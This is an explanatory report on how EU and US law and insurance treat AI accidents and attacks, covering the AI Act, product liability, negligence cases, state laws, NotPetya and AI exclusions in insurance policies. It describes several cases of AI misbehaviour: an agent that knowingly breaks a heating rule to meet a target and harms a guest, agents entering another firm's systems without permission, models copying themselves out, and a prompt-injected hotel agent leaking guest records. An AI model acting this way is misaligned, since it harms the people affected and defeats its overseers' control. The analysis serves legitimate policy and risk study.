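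Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Article 15(5) requires them to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". For a tool that ranks job applicants, Article 15(4) covers the misreading of a badly scanned CV, while Article 15(5) covers an applicant who doctors her CV to fool the tool.

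Article 8 lets providers take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, even though "as resilient as possible" in Article 15(4) sounds like the stricter standard. A provider would probably breach Article 15(4) by leaving out a cheap, well-known backup, but probably not by failing to use a better method it had no way of knowing about. Article 15(4) suggests backups and fail-safe plans, which work better against random faults than against attackers.

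What counts as "appropriate" depends on the danger. More people will try to fool a tool that ranks police recruits than one that ranks applicants for summer jobs at a café, and they may do more harm if they succeed. Article 15(5) also requires measures, where appropriate, to detect, respond to and resolve attacks. This assumes that some attacks will succeed, so Article 15(5) doesn't require a worst-case guarantee.

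Neither paragraph contains a number, but the Act does more to support average-case claims than worst-case ones. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 9 requires them to test against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. They have no similar duty to declare how long an expert needed to defeat the system. An employer comparing two ranking tools can therefore look up their accuracy but may not know which is easier to fool.

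Researchers have started to work on these gaps. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the provisions and try to connect their legal terms to machine-learning research. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate, with controls proportionate to the risk.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

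A user with a valid account is not obviously an unauthorised third party. The Act deals with such users mainly through "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3 defines as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition covers foreseeable deliberate harm, but also a well-meaning manager who uses the applicant-ranking tool to decide whom to dismiss.

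Article 9 requires providers to estimate and evaluate the risks from such misuse. It then requires measures against the risks identified in an earlier step, which covers only the intended use. A provider could therefore argue that it must assess misuse but not prevent it, though this argument looks weak because the article also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable overall.

The EU was more precise in July 2026, when it amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system has some other purpose, the ban applies only if the following conditions are met:

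- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical changes.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Because the ban uses the word "reproducible", it might not cover a model that produced such an image at random, once in a million ordinary requests. It would probably cover a model that produced the image for anyone who knew the right request. According to the regulation's introductory recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider could therefore comply even if an exceptional expert might still get around its safeguards. Users break the rule only if they generate the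 material on purpose.

### Postponed dates and missing standards

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in the Omnibus because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties for general-purpose models already apply. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency AICEP, explains when the Commission can enforce them.

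| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Applies from 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement for new general-purpose models | From August 2026 |
| Enforcement for existing general-purpose models | From August 2027 |
| Ban on systems that generate the intimate or abusive material above | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

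A high-risk system is exempt from the high-risk duties if its type and model was already on the market before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This exemption makes more sense for accidents than for attacks. If neither a system nor its use changes, its accidental failure rate should stay about the same, but attackers keep learning. The exemption might also discourage providers from redesigning their defences, because a significant redesign would trigger all the high-risk duties.

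A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for AI standards in 2023, and in the Omnibus the EU acknowledged that the delay in delivering them had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Until there is a standard for resisting attacks, each provider has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means, without knowing whether the regulator will agree.

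A high-risk system may also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. If it meets certain conditions in that law, regulators must treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The recitals limit this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers, so a provider that had secured its servers but ignored manipulated inputs shouldn't benefit.

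### The code for the most capable models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market, to test their models adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that don't sign it must demonstrate compliance by other means. Signing the code doesn't give a provider a legal presumption of compliance.

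The code's safety chapter may still have influence outside the EU. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a minimum standard of practice that may indicate what people will expect of developers worldwide. METR (2025) used it as the main basis for an example safety framework that any company can copy.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* treats the theft of a model very differently from a jailbreak. To guard against theft, signatories must name the attackers they plan to withstand. These must include outsiders comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, and who already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. If "several months" means three, that is about 4,800 hours of expert work.

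For jailbreaks, the chapter requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but it does not state how much attacker effort they must withstand. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, a tiny fraction of the effort that the chapter assumes for theft. Whether a safeguard that can be broken this quickly is "sufficiently robust" depends on the harm it is meant to prevent and on how the regulator interprets the phrase.

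Signatories also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and can express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate". They must include a safety margin for the possibility that someone circumvents their safeguards, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. The strictness of these rules therefore depends on which criteria the EU's AI Office accepts.

After a serious incident involving its model, a signatory must normally make a first report within these limits:

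| Incident | Days after the signatory learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 |

### An outsider, a user and the system itself

The same harm can fall under different duties depending on who brought it about.

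| Who causes the harm | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who attacks the system | Resilience against attack, Article 15(5) | Security against named attackers |
| A user who misuses it | Assessment of foreseeable misuse, Article 9 | Safeguards that hold under adversarial pressure |
| The system, acting unbidden | Resilience to faults, Article 15(4), and human oversight, Article 14 | Measures against loss of control and against the model as an insider |

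The line between outsiders and users is hard to draw. Suppose a customer logs in to his own account and tricks a system into showing him another customer's file. The provider could argue that he was an authorised user, and a regulator could reply that he was not authorised to see that file. The regulator's reading seems better, since otherwise Article 15(5) would not cover attackers who open an account.

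The duties for high-risk systems apply poorly to misaligned ones. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule to finish its task isn't a third party, and its behaviour is a "fault" only in a loose sense. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and stop a high-risk system, but this has limited use if the system hides what it is doing or acts before anyone can respond.

The code is clearer about this. It lists loss of control among the four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, and its definition of insider threats includes AI models that copy themselves out of the company. But the chairs who led the drafting assumed that the duties for systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

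### Liability for harm that a criminal helps to cause

Regulators enforce the AI Act, but people who suffer harm can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for certain kinds of harm from a defective product even if it wasn't negligent.

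A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they assess this. They must also presume a defect if victims show that the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. Once Article 15(5) applies, a breach of it could therefore help a victim's claim.

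Article 13 of the directive covers harm that a defect and a third party cause together. Suppose a burglar opens a smart lock through a security flaw and injures the owner. The manufacturer must compensate the owner in full, although national law may let it recover money from the burglar. A court can reduce the compensation if the owner was also at fault, for example by ignoring a security update.

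The manufacturer doesn't have to make an unbreakable lock. It normally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. But it can't defend itself by showing that the lock was sound when sold if the flaw came from its failure to provide a necessary security update.

American negligence law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. State courts make most of this law, and a victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. A deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a shared hallway. Earlier crimes in the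 building had made another one foreseeable, and the landlord had let security lapse.

One well-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). If $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss, a defendant who leaves it out is negligent when

$$B < P L.$$

This resembles the British rule on reasonably practicable precautions, but it doesn't give safety extra weight. Following industry practice isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them.

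American courts don't impose a general duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes. They are more willing to find a duty if the defendant has a special relationship with the victim, as a landlord has with a tenant, or if its own conduct created the risk. Courts have not settled whether a model developer owes such a duty to someone whom a stranger defrauds using its chatbot.

### Disclosure and reasonable care in American state laws

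California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must also explain how the company protects its unreleased models from theft. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers both users who get expert help with weapons from a model and models that evade their developers' control.

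New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes much the same approach but allows 72 hours for reporting incidents instead of California's usual 15 days. The version the legislature passed in June would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders agreed to replace it with a text closer to California's.

Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Developers would also have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut a model down and a yearly audit by an outside firm.

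| Law | Main duty | Question for a court |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Disclosure | Did the developer publish an honest framework and follow it? |
| RAISE Act | Disclosure | Did the developer publish its safety plans, follow them and report incidents in time? |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Reasonable care, with an audit | Did the developer do enough to prevent the harm? |

Suppose a developer announces that it will test its safeguards for ten hours and does so, but an attacker defeats them after more than ten hours of trying. The developer has probably complied with a disclosure law. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether ten hours of testing was enough. An auditor can confirm that the tests took place, but can't judge whether they were adequate without a standard, either from the law or the auditor's own.

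A duty of reasonable care is harder for a developer to plan around, because a court may not decide what it required until after a disaster. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people would use them in high-risk settings. Supporters could answer that negligence law already requires reasonable care from everyone else. They could make the same argument under disclosure laws, because a victim's lawyer can compare a developer's published framework with what other developers do.

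### The hijacked customer-service agent

Suppose a hotel chain with guests in Europe and the United States runs a customer-service agent built on another company's general-purpose model. An outsider sends the agent a message that takes control of it, and the agent sends him the records of 5,000 guests.

Article 15(5) describes this kind of attack, but it almost certainly doesn't apply here because answering hotel guests isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. If the chain had used the agent to screen job applicants instead, the article would apply from December 2027, unless the system was already on the market, in which case it would apply only after a significant redesign.

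If the model's developer has signed the code, it may have duties under it. The leak of one hotel chain's records is unlikely to be a systemic risk, but it could be a serious cybersecurity breach or an infringement of fundamental-rights law. The developer might then have to report it within five or fifteen days of learning that its model was involved.

EU data protection law is more demanding. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the hotel chain to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, and normally to report a breach within 72 hours. In a 2023 case brought after hackers stole personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack doesn't in itself prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation holding the data has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and can't escape liability merely because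 a third party caused the harm. The court also held that victims may claim compensation for a well-founded fear that someone will misuse their data.

The Product Liability Directive doesn't help the guests, because a leak alone isn't damage it covers. It does cover the destruction of private data, so the result could differ if the attacker had used the agent to delete guests' holiday photographs. It would also cover a guest's injuries if the attacker had made the agent unlock her room and then hurt her.

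In the United States, the guests could sue the hotel chain for negligence. Pennsylvania's highest court allowed a similar claim in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), after criminals stole the data of about 62,000 employees from a medical centre. The court held that the employer had a duty to take reasonable care to protect data it had collected and stored on an internet-connected system. Courts in other states may be less willing to allow such claims, especially if the victims have lost only money or time.

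The result of Hand's test then depends on whether the court accepts the probability of an accidental leak or that of a successful attack. Suppose the leak costs each guest $200, or $1 million in total. For $20,000 a year, the chain could have limited the agent to the record of the guest it was talking to, which would have prevented nearly all of the loss. If the chance of an accidental leak is one in 1,000 a year, the precaution saves about $1,000 a year in expected losses, and leaving it out looks reasonable. If the chance of a successful attack is 5% a year, it saves about $50,000, and leaving it out looks negligent. Since attacks on such agents are foreseeable, the second estimate is the right one, although the chain would have had much less data for it.

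The American disclosure laws would add little. They apply to the model's developer, not the hotel chain, and a $1 million loss is far below SB 53's $1 billion financial threshold for a catastrophe.

The GDPR still applies when no outsider is involved, since it covers accidental as well as unlawful disclosure. For example, a guest with a valid login might persuade the agent to hand over the records, or the agent might attach them to a reply unprompted because that seems the quickest way to finish a task. In the United States, the guests might have an easier claim if the agent acted by itself, because no criminal act came between the company's conduct and the harm.

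The hotel chain is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chain may be able to pass some of the cost to the model's developer or an insurer, depending on its contracts.

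## Insuring accidents and insuring attacks

The hotel chain could insure against the cost of a leak, if an insurer will cover it at an affordable price. An insurer pools the risks of many clients. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year, each can pay a little over $10,000 to be covered for the full loss. Pooling works only for some kinds of loss.

### What makes a loss insurable

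An insurer looks for accidental losses, a record from which to estimate their probability, many clients whose losses are independent, and a worst year it could survive. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly longer list, condensed from one Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The paper's list also includes whether buyer and seller can agree on a premium, and moral hazard, which is the risk that the buyer will cause the loss on purpose or take less care once insured.

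| Condition | Accidents with AI | Attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The policyholder didn't choose the loss | Usually met | Usually met, as with burglary |
| Past losses predict future ones | Partly, until the model or its use changes | Poorly, because attackers adapt |
| Clients' losses are independent | Often, unless a shared model fails on common tasks | Not if one method works on many clients |
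| The insurer can survive its worst year | Yes, if losses are independent | Only with a cap on the total |

Attacks can meet the first condition, which depends on whether the policyholder chose the loss. A householder doesn't choose to be burgled. Insurers refuse to pay for the policyholder's own deliberate wrongs. For example, a company that knowingly misleads investors about what its AI can do shouldn't expect its insurer to cover the resulting lawsuit. Moral hazard is harder to deal with. If the hotel chain knows its insurer will pay for a leak, it has less reason to spend $20,000 a year on limiting what its agent can see.

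The second condition is hard to meet even for accidents. Developers can estimate failure rates from ordinary use, but an insurer also needs to know what failures cost. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any dedicated AI policy, and two of the specialist sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had been in the business for less than two years.

A long record of losses from attacks could still mislead an insurer. Suppose an insurer charges each of its 1,000 clients $10,000 a year because their yearly chance of a $1 million loss has always been 1%. Someone then publishes an attack that raises that chance to 5%. Expected claims rise from $10 million to $50 million a year, but the insurer can't raise its premiums until the policies renew.

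### A thousand clients with one model

The third condition matters most for the size of a bad year. If the 1,000 clients' losses are independent, the insurer should expect 10 losses a year, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 3.1.$$

An insurer with $20 million available for claims would run short in only about 0.15% of years.

Now suppose that all 1,000 clients use the same AI model, and that there is a 1% chance this year that a single flaw will be discovered and cause a loss for every one of them. The expected number of losses is still 10, but there is a 99% chance of no losses and a 1% chance of 1,000 at once, which would cost $1 billion.

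Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. If $N$ clients each have a chance $p$ of a loss, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two clients' losses, the standard deviation of the number of losses is

$$\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]}.$$

| Correlation | Expected losses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

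Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, and adding more clients hardly helps. With 100,000 clients and independent losses, the insurer would expect 1,000 losses with a standard deviation of about 31, or 3% of the mean, but with a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 995, nearly as large as the mean.

Correlation also raises the premium, because the insurer has to keep more money in reserve and its investors want a return on it. Suppose they want 8% a year. A reserve of $20 million costs $1.6 million a year, or $1,600 per client on top of the $10,000 in expected claims. A reserve of $1 billion costs $80 million, so each client would have to pay about $90,000 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Few would buy that. (A large insurer could use the same reserve to cover unrelated disasters, such as hurricanes, so the real premium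 would be lower.)

### Shared models and shared accidents

An attacker can exploit a flaw that would otherwise cause scattered losses to cause many losses at once. Suppose the shared model fails on one input in a million, each failure costs the client $1 million, and the developer needs ten days to repair the flaw. If each client sends 1,000 queries a day, each has about a 1% chance of triggering the flaw by accident in that time, so the insurer can expect about ten losses among the 1,000 clients. An attacker who knows the failing input could cause losses at all 1,000 in one night.

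But some accidents affect many clients at once, even without an attacker. If an update makes the model miscalculate sales tax, every client that uses it for invoices starts undercharging on the same day. Nobody has to search for the flaw, because it affects a common task. An insurer therefore can't tell which losses are independent just by separating accidents from attacks. It also has to know how many clients share the model and how often ordinary work would expose a flaw.

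Leung and colleagues call the dependence of many companies on a few models "foundation model concentration" and consider it the only genuinely new insurability problem among the AI risks they studied. They judge that it violates the conditions on independence, maximum loss and an affordable premium. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but couldn't readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

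Their ratings for hallucination are less convincing. They say it meets all six of their conditions, including independence, but one of their examples of a shared failure is an update that makes a model hallucinate on certain prompts. Hallucinations may well be independent in most years but strongly correlated after a bad update, and an insurer that based its premiums on ordinary years would then have charged too little.

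Spreading clients across several models makes the largest losses less likely. If five models each serve 200 clients, and each independently has a 1% chance of a flaw that hits all its users, the chance of a shared loss rises from 1% to 4.9%, but the loss will almost always be $200 million instead of $1 billion. However, the five models may share weaknesses, and an attacker can try the same method on all of them.

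### NotPetya and the war exclusion

Insurers faced many of these problems with cyberattacks. Older property policies were often unclear about whether they covered them, so insurers could have to cover cyber losses for which they had never charged a premium. The industry calls this "silent" cover.

The malware NotPetya, released in June 2017, showed how much silent cover could cost. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), it entered the drug company Merck's network through an update to accounting software used by businesses in Ukraine. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and eventually more than 40,000, and it spread to at least 64 countries. Zywave reports that Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion.

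Merck had "all risks" property insurance, which expressly covered the corruption of computer data. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and their consultants had concluded that Russia was very likely behind the attack. The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will. The court disagreed, holding that courts must read exclusions narrowly, that this one required military action, and that it did not apply to an attack on a civilian accounting firm and its customers, whether or not a government was responsible. The trial judge had pointed out that the insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common and had not changed the wording.

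About $700 million was still in dispute when the case reached the state's supreme court. Merck and the remaining insurers settled just before the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). The food company Mondelez had settled a similar case with Zurich in 2022, so the two Merck rulings remained the only case law.

Quoting an earlier ruling on the herbicide Agent Orange, the appeal court also said that war exclusions exist to free insurers from liability where it is "impossible to evaluate the risks". In other words, insurers lack a usable record for judging the risk of war. War also tends to damage many policyholders at once.

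### Lloyd's rules on state-backed attacks

Lloyd's of London, a market in which many separate syndicates sell insurance, dealt with silent cover first. It required its syndicates to make clear whether their policies covered cyber losses, starting with property damage policies in January 2020 (Lloyd's, 2019).

Lloyd's then turned to correlated losses. In an August 2022 bulletin, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lloyd’s Insurers Must Exclude Catastrophic State-Backed Cyber-Attacks* (2022), it warned that the damage from state-backed attacks and "their ability to spread" created a systemic risk to insurers. From 31 March 2023, dedicated cyber policies had to exclude losses from war and, as Browne Jacobson's *State backed cyber attacks* explains, from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The rule therefore depends on the scale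 of the damage as well as the attacker's identity, so insurers could still cover a state-backed theft from one company.

An exclusion that depends on the attacker's identity is hard to apply. Mallesons, in *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions for "state backed cyber-attack"*, notes that the insurer has to prove which state was responsible if no government has named it. Some syndicates complained that the rule put them at a disadvantage against insurers outside Lloyd's, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024). Lloyd's updated its requirements in May 2024.

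### Security as a condition of cover

Cyber insurers also learned to require precautions, such as backups and a second login step, before selling a policy. Leung and colleagues cite Talesh's finding that cyber insurers act as de facto regulators when they turn disputed risks into underwriting standards.

The mechanism could work for AI. Suppose a $1 million policy costs $50,000 a year for a client with a 5% chance of a successful attack and $10,000 for a client with a 1% chance. A precaution that cuts the chance from 5% to 1% saves the client $40,000 a year in premiums, so it is worth taking if it costs less than that, even if no law requires it. But the insurer has to be able to check that the client has taken the precaution, and know roughly how much it reduces the risk.

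AIUC ties its policies to an audit against its own standard. Leung and colleagues would go further for agents that can access private data, read material from strangers and send messages out. They think companies should remove one of these three abilities before relying on insurance, because the weakness comes from the agent's design rather than bad luck. Tying coverage to such a change is a promising use of insurance against attacks, because it gives the hotel chain a reason to limit its agent's access, which would also reduce the cost of accidents.

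### Where the comparison with cyber fails

Like a shared model failure, NotPetya arrived through a trusted supplier's update. But AI risk differs from cyber risk in ways that matter to insurers.

A shared AI accident may have no attacker. Lloyd's could remove some of its most dangerous correlated losses by excluding state-backed attacks, but a similar exclusion would not apply to the sales tax error. To avoid such losses, an insurer would have to exclude failures of the model itself, which are much of what a client wants covered.

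Clients also have less control over the model than over their own computers. The hotel chain can install a security update or keep backups, but it can't retrain a model that belongs to another company. Leung and colleagues argue that this reduces moral hazard, because clients can't make the model fail. It also means insurers' conditions on clients can only limit the damage when the model fails. But a developer that hosts its model can withdraw a faulty version for everyone at once, whereas Merck had to deal with its infected machines itself.

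Finally, it can be hard to tell whether AI caused a loss. Leung and colleagues point out that AI may be the cause, the tool, the faulty product or part of the background. If a receptionist uses a chatbot to translate an allergy warning and then serves the wrong dish, a lawyer could describe the harm as an AI failure or as ordinary carelessness.

### The exclusions of January 2026

American insurers have begun to exclude AI from their standard policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts forms that many of them use, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces all three.

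| Form | Part of the policy | Excluded harm arising out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury covers wrongs such as libel. The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". None of them distinguishes accidents from attacks. If a criminal hijacked the hotel's agent to unlock a guest's room and hurt her, CG 40 47 would probably exclude the claim, as it probably would if the agent had unlocked the door by mistake.

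The Merck ruling may not help policyholders much, although it suggests courts will read these exclusions narrowly. The opinion lists cases in which New Jersey courts enforced broad exclusions because their wording was clear, including one for claims "arising out of and in the course of employment". The AI forms also use "arising out of", and unlike the war exclusion they name the new risk directly.

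PropertyCasualty360 says that ISO's general liability policies were not written with generative AI in mind and that the exclusions clarify this. It adds that attaching an exclusion will generally reduce cover, because the policies didn't exclude AI before. Both can be true because a policy that doesn't mention AI can still cover AI losses, even if no one priced that risk. This is known as silent cover.

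Some insurers have written much broader exclusions. Leung and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley filed an "absolute" AI exclusion for the policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans, and they judged that it would exclude 39 of the 55 AI threats on their list. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* reports that one insurer defines AI as any machine-based system that produces predictions, content or decisions from input data. That definition could include software that companies have used for years.

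People in the industry disagree about how widely insurers have excluded AI losses. In July 2026, Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026) claimed that existing policies already covered most AI losses and that cyber, professional and directors' policies had no AI exclusions. A week later, *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) claimed that insurers were rapidly adding sweeping exclusions to cyber and professional policies. Berkley's filing shows that the first article's claim is too broad, but neither writer says how many policies contain an exclusion, and both work in arranging cover.

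### Dedicated AI policies and their gaps

Companies can also buy insurance written for AI. Leung and colleagues compared the 55 threats with 26 policies, add-ons and exclusions, and found that insurers had a visible position on 461 of the combinations.

| Position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cover claimed | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

These figures are based on what insurers say in public, often in marketing, so the share of risks they would actually cover is probably lower. The researchers treat 52.7% as an upper bound.

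Insurers claim to cover some attacks as well as accidents. Eight products mention or appear to include hallucination, and eight include data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. This suggests that insurers don't regard an attack as uninsurable just because it is intentional.

The oldest product, Munich Re's aiSure, has existed since 2018. The seller of an AI system guarantees its performance to customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. The premium grows with the volume of use, and each guarantee has its own limit. Armilla and AIUC offer broader liability cover, with limits of $25 million and $50 million. These limits cap what the insurer can lose on a single claim, but an insurer with 1,000 policies limited to $25 million each could still owe $25 billion if all of them paid out in full.

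Coverage has substantial gaps. The insurer Coalition sells an add-on that pays for the response to a deepfake, but if the deepfake persuades an employee to transfer money, recovering that money depends on the wording of a separate crime policy. No product that Leung and colleagues examined expressly covers losses from employees' use of unapproved AI tools, and none covers the combined losses of many insurers' clients when a model they share fails.

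Cover doesn't closely follow the incidents that people report, either. None of the 3,054 public incidents in a companion study was caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, yet seven products claim to cover it. Only three claim to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type of incident. The lack of reported drift incidents is weak evidence that drift is harmless, because a slow decline in accuracy seldom makes the news.

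For shared failures, the researchers consider arrangements that insurers already use for other disasters. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, for example, and lose their money if a specified event occurred. But nobody has agreed on a suitable event. A bond that paid out after a 24-hour outage would pay nothing if a model stayed online but miscalculated everyone's taxes. A government could also promise to cover losses above some threshold, as the United States does for terrorism, though the researchers expect this only after a major loss. Before then, they expect insurers to cap their total payouts for failures of a shared model or exclude such failures altogether.

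### Harm that an agent chose to cause

Policies mostly assume that harm is either an accident or a person's deliberate act. Suppose the hotel chain lets an agent manage its heating. The agent knows it must never turn off the heating in an occupied wing, but does so one January night to meet an energy target, and a guest becomes seriously ill. There was no attack on the system, and nobody at the company wanted this to happen.

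The AI exclusion, CG 40 47, depends on the technology involved, unlike the exclusion for assault or battery "committed by anyone" that is also among ISO's new forms for 2026, which depends on what someone did. If the agent counts as generative AI, the insurer can therefore refuse the claim without asking whether the agent chose to break the rule.

Without that exclusion, the chain would have a good case for coverage. Standard general liability policies exclude injury that the insured expected or intended. The insured are the chain and its people, so the agent's intention shouldn't count, and to them the illness was an accident. That could change if managers had seen the agent break the rule before and left it running, since the insurer could then argue that they expected the harm.

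Cyber policies often cover unauthorised access to a computer system, but the agent used access the chain had given it. Merck's property policies covered computer failures caused by "a malicious act directed at" the policyholder, and an agent trying to save energy shows no obvious malice. In its public materials, Armilla promises cover for "AI Agent Failures", which fits better, though an insurer might argue that an agent that met its target didn't fail. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that cover may depend on how the victim's lawyer words the claim, so the same incident could lead to a claim under one policy or another.

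An outside victim may find it easier to claim. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, as a human intruder would. A cyber policy that covers unauthorised access may not require the intruder to be human.

An insurer could avoid much of the argument about intention by covering anything an agent does against its written instructions, whatever the agent's reasons, up to a fixed amount. The premium would still be hard to set. A misaligned model that waits for an opportunity leaves no record of claims to price from, and if 1,000 clients use copies of it, many of those copies might get the same opportunity in the same week, so the insurer would also need to cap its total payout for all copies of one model.
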